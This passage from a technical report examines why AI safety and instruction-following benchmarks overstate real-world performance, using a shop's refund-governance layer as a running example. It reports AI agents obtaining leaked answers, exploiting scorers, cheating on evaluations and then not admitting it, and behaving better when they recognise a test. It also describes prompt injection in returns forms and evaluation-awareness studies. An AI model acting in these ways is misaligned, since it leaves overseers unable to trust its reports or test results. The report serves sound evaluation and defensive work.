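One reason is that many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises the formatting of an email archive can label all the archive's prompts correctly without having learned anything about attacks. A separate classifier trained to identify each prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also fell, by an average of 12.5 points, on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

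The results also varied unpredictably around the average. On one mixed dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool results. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them, despite a cross-validated AUC of 0.998.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A feature's retention is

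*r* = the lowest value, over all datasets *i*, of (weight without dataset *i*) / (weight with every dataset)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all datasets included and never falls below 1.9 when any one is left out, its retention is 0.95, and it probably reflects something that attacks have in common. Another feature seemed to separate attacks from harmless prompts well, but it kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

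Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, as were 44% of those in Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's share rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

None of seven standard remedies came close to closing the gap:

| Remedy | Change in overall result on unseen datasets |
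|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that its internal features do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give them somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Delete the shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

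Removing the directions that identify datasets raised detection on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Fomin's explanation is that information about a prompt's source partly overlaps with information about whether it is dangerous, so removing one damages the other. Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

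Narrow coverage probably explains some of the gap. The password attacks all come from two closely related sources, which Fomin merged and left out together, so the classifier had to recognise a kind of attack it had never seen. Its accuracy of 79.4% reflects missing examples as much as formatting. Combining the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers into one AUC may also exaggerate the fall, since their scales could differ. The test can understate dependence on format too, because datasets built by similar methods share quirks that leaving out only one of them won't expose.

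A test set from the same sources as the training data is almost worthless as a check on generalisation, so a company choosing a guardrail model should ask for results on a dataset that the developers never used.

### New kinds of instruction and new wording

IFEval, a popular 2023 benchmark of how well chatbots follow instructions, asks for answers that meet conditions a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It has only 25 kinds of condition, and some developers built training data from the same list. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new kinds. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, while models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

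Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting, but they also chose the new conditions to be challenging. As with Qwen3Guard-8B's fall on new prompts, we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from overfitting and how much from difficulty. One of their smaller experiments is more convincing because it keeps the kinds of condition the same and changes only the numbers. For example, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range did consistently worse than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better.

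A new benchmark cannot reveal a problem that neither it nor the old one measures. Further training raised one model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. An over-trained model that was asked to work out a flower shop's best price and include certain keywords only repeated the keywords. Scores on IFEval and IFBench rose because both check whether a response meets conditions like the keyword requirement, not whether the answer is good. The conditions in both also apply to the whole response, never to one part of it, according to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test.

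IFBench has since become a target itself. According to Ai2, which built it, Artificial Analysis added IFBench to the index it uses to rank models. Artificial Analysis data published by Price Per Token show a best score of 82.9% by 2 December 2026 and an average of 50.0% across 242 models. Models may have become better at following unfamiliar instructions, or developers may have started training for IFBench's conditions. Finding out would require testing models on another set of unseen conditions.

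Rewording existing items takes less work. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did this for several benchmarks. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, 28 of 34 models did worse on the reworded questions than on the originals, 5 did about the same and 1 did better. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found lower scores for two small models on reworded school science questions.

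*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording questions turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If memorisation of the original wording were the whole explanation, the second kind of change would be rare. The paper concludes that some apparent signs of contamination may just be sensitivity to wording, which a model can show without having seen the test.

The way researchers count results can also produce an alarming drop. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ten variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Each variant reworded the prompt, added a harmless extra condition or changed a detail such as the number of words. GPT-5 held up best among 46 models, but its score still fell 18.3%, from 95.9% to about 78%.

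GPT-5 had to pass one prompt to earn the first score and all ten variants to earn the second. A model that passed each variant with a 95.9% chance, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its result is compatible with no fall in average accuracy, and the drop does not measure overfitting. Passing all ten is still a reasonable standard for a governance layer, since an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until something works.

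Dong and colleagues used one language model to write the variants and another to look for faulty ones. The checker could read the scoring code, and it caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed cases. This figure may be a little high, because Dong and colleagues had used the same cases to refine the checker's instructions.

### A detection procedure

The shop's developers can combine these methods by running the tuned and untuned cores on the released cases, with a frozen copy of everything else. They then rerun both cores after each change listed in the table, making one change at a time so that they can tell which change mattered.

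| Change | What a lost gain can reveal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rename** files, customers and tools | A rule that depends on a literal name, such as the file rule | A name may carry information the policy uses, such as "draft" or "approved" |
| **Reorder** search results, attachments and fields | A rule that depends on position | Order may have a meaning, such as the newest order first |
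| **Reword** the attacks and the customers' messages | A rule or guardrail model that depends on phrasing, such as the phrase rule | The new text may ask for something else, or be a weaker attack |
| **Change the output format** of the tools | A rule that depends on layout | The live system may guarantee the old layout, or the new one may push text beyond the model's limit |
| **Swap the benchmark** for one by other authors | A dependence on any habit of the first benchmark, including habits nobody thought to change | A lost gain may come from harder cases or narrow coverage, and the two benchmarks may share habits |

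Harness-Delta Attribution can complement these tests because it looks for the shortcut in the code. The first four changes would not reveal the £75 cap on refunds, because the cap depends on amounts. The developers should therefore also vary the numbers without changing the correct verdict, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with sentence limits. For example, a legitimate refund of £90 would reveal the cap.

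The developers should have different people write several new sentences for the attacks, because replacing the template with a single new sentence would show only how the core handles that sentence. Someone who hasn't seen the core's rules should then confirm that each case still has the same correct verdict under the policy.

The comparison with the untuned core corrects for changes that make every case harder, but not for changes that make the attacks weaker. Suppose the reworded attacks are clumsy, and only 12 succeed against the untuned core instead of 40. Six of these are misdirected refunds, which the payee rule stops. The rule's net gain falls from 19 cases to 5, because it still blocks the customer with the expired card. It appears to have lost 3.5 points, though it works as it did before. The developers should first check that the new attacks succeed about as often against the untuned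 core, and rewrite the ones that don't.

They should also report an interval for each lost gain. For each case, count a correct result as 1 and a wrong one as 0, averaging any repeated runs, and calculate

*d* = (tuned − untuned, released) − (tuned − untuned, changed)

The lost gain is the average of *d*, and its standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of cases. With the phrase rule and all 400 cases reworded, *d* is 1 for 30 cases and 0 for the rest, so the lost gain is 7.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 4.9 to 10.1. With only 40 cases in the same proportions, the interval would be about −1 to 16, and the developers could not rule out chance. A result near zero on so few cases would be equally weak evidence that the core is sound.

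If evaluators try many format changes and report the most damaging one, chance will exaggerate the damage, just as it inflates the score of the best of fifty versions. They should keep that change fixed and test it again on cases they did not use to find it.

Developers can sometimes repair a rule after a confirmed loss instead of deleting it. If the payee rule lost its gain when the fields changed order, its code probably reads the fourth field of the order record instead of the field called `payment_method`. The policy would still justify the rule, and the developers could fix the code in one line.

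## Whether a test can still influence a separated core

A core can keep its gain under every format change, share no code with the benchmark adapter, and still do better in tests than in use. The boundary around the core only controls what passes between files. Another part of the harness can still supply answers, and the tested setup can still differ from the one customers have. Developers also remember what they read in test results, and a language model inside the core may recognise a test from its content.

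### Answers in the harness

A 2026 audit of agent leaderboards found that the harnesses of the top three submissions to Terminal-Bench 2 supplied the agents with answers. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have also described several cases. One agent's program contained encrypted solutions, and the company behind it later publicly apologised. Another developer's setup step uploaded each task's test files, which the developer called an accident. A third agent began by writing itself an instruction file, which in several runs it filled with a solution from the internet.

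The string scan that helps enforce the change rule would probably have missed all three sets of answers. The first was encrypted, the second arrived during setup, and the third was never in the code.

Leaked answers are even easier to miss in a governance test. The answer to a software task is a working program, which looks out of place in a settings file, but each of the shop's 400 cases needs only a yes or no, so all the answers would fit into 50 bytes.

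Terminal-Bench's maintainers responded with rules that depend on who exploited the weakness. If a model completes a task through a loophole, such as finding the solution online, they call it reward hacking and score that trial as zero. If the submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage, or gives the agent information about specific tasks, they call it cheating and remove the whole submission. They decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. The agent with the instruction file lost only the affected trials, while the maintainers removed the other two submissions.

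Developers must now supply a full record of every passing trial, in a standard format called ATIF. An AI judge reads these records, and submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their own records before they submit. This could help developers find accidents like the uploaded test files, but a dishonest developer could also keep rewriting the harness until the judge flagged no problems, using its verdict as another score to tune against.

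NIST (2025) also gives reading the records as its main advice. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the logs of its own past agent evaluations. There were too many logs for people to read, so language models read them first and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. NIST found that some agents had obtained solutions and others had exploited the scorer.

NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If cheating happens in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 20 random records has an 82% chance of seeing none of it, and would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A model can read every record, though it will make mistakes. If 4 of the shop's 400 records show cheating, and the model catches 95% of cheating but also flags 2% of the records without cheating, people will have about 12 records to read instead of 400. About 8 of those will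 be false alarms, so someone has to check the flagged records before accusing anybody.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked them about it, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the step where they cheated. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on its capability.

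In one case, AISI misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. One model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This is another reason for a benchmark adapter to report unsupported cases openly, since an agent given an impossible case can cause more trouble than a wrong score.

NIST also suggests closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules in the task prompt, and agreeing on what agents may use in each benchmark. For the shop, that would mean deciding whether the agent has internet access during the test. If it has no access in live use, the tester should block access during the test too.

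Separation keeps the attack labels away from the core and makes the adapter short enough for one person to read. It does not cover the rest of the harness, so the tester should build the test environment from the frozen release and then review all 400 logs. The shop's log records the rule and the facts behind each verdict, so a reviewer can check whether they explain the result. For example, the log explains a blocked refund well if it shows the payee rule and an account that was not on the order. If no rule applies to a blocked case, the core may have received the answer some other way. The reviewer should also read the failures, since the log of a wrongly blocked customer may reveal a rule that depends on something in the benchmark.

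### A setup that customers do not have

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

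ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September about an earlier model, explains the two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It changes how the model works on a task, so it is not a benchmark adapter in the sense used here, despite its name.

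| Reasoning effort | Score, standard / Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, standard / Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% / 98.6% | 26 / 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% / 98.4% | 37 / 18 |
| High | 54.8% / 99.9% | 41 / 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% / 98.4% | 48 / 19 |

The adapted setup cost less at every effort level, so spending more on computation does not explain its lead. The setup also changed what the benchmark seemed to show about the model, since going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points on the standard harness and almost nothing on the adapted one. ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With both setups at high effort, the gap was 45 points.

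Both columns report legitimate scores. The adapted result is the better guide to how the model will perform in a product that preserves its reasoning between steps. A buyer whose product discards that reasoning should expect something closer to the standard result.

An earlier dispute produced a rule for deciding when an adapted setup is legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran it with two settings that preserved its reasoning and condensed old context, and it scored 38.3%, ahead of the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings if their developers did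 not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user of the company's API can turn them on. Chollet conceded that comparisons are less even when each company uses its own settings, but accepted this as long as everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost.

A harness that breaks Chollet's rule can score just as well. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The 97.1% and 98.6% scores alone don't show which of the two setups was the general one.

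Time limits can matter as much as memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re switched an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2, and its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the time budget for each task, so the model could do the tasks in either harness but had been running out of time in Terminus 2.

In the same audit, Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them to produce version 2.1. The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and barely changed their order. The largest effect from the choice of harness was more than twice the largest effect from these repairs, which covered nearly a third of the benchmark.

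A governance layer adds work to every action, so time limits can make its scores misleading. If a slow core makes a legitimate task time out, the scorer counts a loss of utility, but if it makes an attack time out, the scorer may count a successful defence. The shop could therefore lower its attack success rate by making the core slower. Reporting timed-out cases separately or repeating the test with a longer limit would expose this.

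The opposite error is to give the core more time in the test than it has in use. Suppose the core sends a request to staff whenever the shop's guardrail model takes more than two seconds to reach a verdict. If one live request in ten exceeds that limit, a test without the limit won't show that a tenth of customers have to wait for a person.

For a governance layer, then, Chollet's rule needs an extra condition. A setting may be general and open to everyone, but if most customers leave it off, a score with it on does not describe what protects them. The developers can still publish that score, provided that they put the score for the default settings beside it, much as SPEC separates "base" from "peak". At a minimum, they should disclose:

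- the model versions, the reasoning effort and anything the system keeps between requests
- the limits on time, cost and number of attempts, with a count of the cases that reached them
- which of these settings customers get by default
- any part of the harness that someone wrote or changed after seeing the benchmark
- the total cost of the test

Freezing and hashing the build prevents anyone from changing settings between cases, but the hash identifies only the tested configuration. It can't show that customers have the same one, or that an outside company's model service will behave the same way next month. The shop could compare the live configuration's hash with the tested one's at random times. It could also rerun a few dozen old cases through the live service after each release, with a dummy payment tool so that no money moves.

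### What developers remember

Even with a clean harness and a matching setup, someone still has to read the failures to improve the core. A developer who has read thirty attacks containing the same sentence will remember it. The change rule requires a policy clause for each edit, but it can't stop that sentence from influencing how the developer words the edit. The only way to prevent this is to keep developers from reading such details.

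The shop could therefore split the work between two teams and the people who own the policy.

| Group | May read | May change | Receives after a final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core developers | The policy, the search set and reports of live incidents | The core | The overall result and the policy clauses that failed |
| Test team | The policy, the final cases and all the records | The final cases and the benchmark adapter | Everything |
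| Policy owners | The policy and both teams' reports | The policy | Clauses that failed, and cases the policy does not settle |

The test team owns the adapter because whoever writes it has to study the benchmark's cases closely. If a core developer wrote it, they would bring that knowledge back to their work on the core, even if the adapter and the core shared no code.

When the core developers read that clause 4.2 failed in 3 cases out of 20, they learn that refunds are going to the wrong accounts, and they can write their own cases to find out how. They don't learn a file name or an attacker's wording. If nobody can reproduce the fault, the test team may hand over the failed cases, but it then has to move them to the search set and replace them.

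The shop therefore uses up final cases each time it tests a release. Suppose it has 400 of them and a core that handles about 85% correctly. It can test one release on all 400, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, or four releases on 100 fresh cases each, with a margin of about 7 points. A shop that releases a new core every month will need a steady supply of new cases or have to accept very rough results.

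An edit log lets reviewers check what the access limits achieved. It should record each edit's author, date and clause, along with the test results the author had opened by then. The server should log the opened results automatically, because people forget what they have looked at. A reviewer can then compare the edit's effect on failures the author had read with its effect on the rest. An edit that fixes nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second probably depends on details of particular cases, as the file rule does. The comparison wouldn't catch the phrase rule, which works equally well on both groups.

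The log should include rejected versions too. Without them, nobody can tell whether the released core was the second version or the best of fifty. The log can also show where developers spend their time. If three-quarters of the edits concern refunds but most customer complaints are about personal data, the developers are probably setting their priorities by the benchmark.

Another safeguard is to decide in advance which changes need no new approval. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices calls for a "Predetermined Change Control Plan", which specifies the modifications planned as a system evolves and how to validate and assess them. The shop's plan might allow the developers to move the guardrail model's threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 after a monthly review of live decisions. A benchmark result alone would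 not justify moving it, and any value outside the range would need the policy owners' approval.

These arrangements are hard for a small company. A company with three developers can't spare a separate test team, but it can pay an outsider to write and keep the final test cases. In a larger company, the teams may sit next to each other and share a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. Issues in Science and Technology recommends several evaluators with different incentives, so they don't all have the same reason to be lenient.

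Coding agents need the same limits as people, since they may write much of the core. An agent working in a folder that contains the final test cases can read them all in seconds, and any notes it saves can carry the details into later sessions. Its workspace should exclude the test files, and it should have no access to the test team's records. The final cases should also be unpublished, because folder permissions don't help if the agent's model already saw the cases in training.

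### Training a judge on cases like the test

Developers can also bring what they learn from a test into the core through the training data for a judge, a model that rules on proposed actions. The change rule is hard to apply to a judge, as it is to any guardrail model.

Anthropic's researchers met a version of this problem while training their Claude models to behave better. One of their tests puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant did not act unethically. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for behaving well,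 the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it leaves developers less able to detect misbehaviour without reducing it much in general.

They then tried quite different training data, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and never has to choose an action of its own. Training on this data matched the best earlier result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on an audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour.

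The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resembling the test, because the two sets of examples also differed in answer quality. In the advice set, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a set of written principles. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on it. The experiments also tested a model's own behavior, and a guardrail model that judges other systems' actions might respond differently to training.

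Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the original test, so that training could not have included information about it. The shop could likewise record when each benchmark became public and compare that date with the training dates of the models in its core.

If the shop trains a judge on poisoned returns forms that resemble the benchmark's, a lower attack success rate on the benchmark will be weak evidence about other attacks. The shop would do better to train on explanations of the policy, such as a staff member working out whether a refund may go to a new card and why. The benchmark would then still test the judge on something it was not trained on. Separation cannot enforce this choice, because training data can resemble the benchmark without containing any of its identifiers. The shop needs a record of where each training example came from,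 and a rule that nobody who has read the test cases may write training examples.

### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, and an inspector with access to the code could have found it. Issues in Science and Technology points out that a model can adapt to test conditions without any human directing it to, and then there may be no line of code for an inspector to find.

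Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several trends that weaken monitoring, which AISI found in pre-release testing. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

That figure alone does not show that the model can recognise a test. If it also wonders about this in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion would carry no information, and any effect on its behaviour would be the same in both settings. If it wonders in only 5% of real conversations, it could behave one way in nearly every test and another way in nearly all its work. The difference between the two rates matters more than the rate in tests, and whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour matters most.

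Anthropic has looked for such changes in audits where an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold on this score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell how much to adjust the audit results.

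A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it had been the most revealing of several changes in earlier work.

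The method would suit a governance layer well. The shop could run every case twice, with and without such a line, and measure

effect of the cue = attack success without the line − attack success with the line

A large effect would be a clear warning, but an effect near zero would be ambiguous. Being tested might not change the models' behaviour, or the models might already have recognised the unlabelled cases as tests, so the line added no new information.

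The shop's result can also be distorted if either the agent or the judge recognises the benchmark. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action in 80 of the 200 attacks when it treats them as real, and the core stops half of those actions. The attack success rate is 20%. If the agent recognises the benchmark and proposes only 40 harmful actions, the rate falls to 10%, although the core still stops only half. The shop can avoid crediting the core with the agent's caution by reporting the share of harmful proposals that the core stops. It can also record one set of proposals and submit it to every version of the core, so that changes in the agent's behaviour don't affect the comparison.

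The judge, a model that decides whether a customer's story is plausible, might behave better in a test than in real use, while the payee rule can't because it is ordinary code. Separation removes the most obvious cues, including the benchmark's name, case numbers and labels, but the text itself can still reveal a test. Invented customers may write neater messages than real ones, and a file called `vip_payouts_old.csv` may look planted to a model trained on accounts of many security tests. Moving decisions from the judge to coded rules reduces this risk where the policy is precise enough.

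Reviewing the judge's written reasoning will catch some cases in which it mentions a test. But AISI found that models often cheated without writing about it, which suggests that the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that a test didn't influence the judge.

### Realistic tests and checks on live traffic

One response is to make the test harder to distinguish from real work. Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The shop could similarly take last month's requests, remove personal details and insert attacks into some of the attached forms. It would still know the correct verdict for every case, and it could run the test before release, before a fault has cost anyone money.

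The developers can check how realistic the test cases are by mixing them with real requests and asking people, or a separate model, to sort them. If the sorters do no better than guessing, the obvious cues have probably gone. The odd-one-out check on GSM1k's new arithmetic problems used the same idea. The check is only partly reassuring, because the judge may notice something that the sorters missed. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

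Checks on live traffic avoid much of this problem because the judge is doing its ordinary work. However, live requests come without correct verdicts, and very few of them are attacks. If the reviewer is another model, it may also miss things. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

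Each method covers some of the other's gaps, and developers of leading models use both. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

The shop could go further and plant test cases in its live traffic, much as retailers use mystery shoppers. The test team would create customers and orders through the normal website and attach a poisoned returns form to some of them. These requests would pass through the live core, and a dummy account would receive any money paid out. Real and planted requests would have the same format, settings and time limits. The test team would still know the correct verdicts, and would have to keep the planted cases rare enough that the overall mix of requests hardly changed.

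Suppose attacks succeed in 10 of 200 cases before release, or 5%. Over the next year, the test team plants 1,000 attacks of the same kind and difficulty, and 100 succeed, or 10%. The gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 8.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge may have recognised the earlier test, the live settings may have drifted, or the core may have depended on the benchmark's format. The developers could find out which by replaying the planted cases in the test environment. If the core stopped more of them there, the developers should look first for a difference in settings and, if there was none, for something in the test environment that the judge could recognise.
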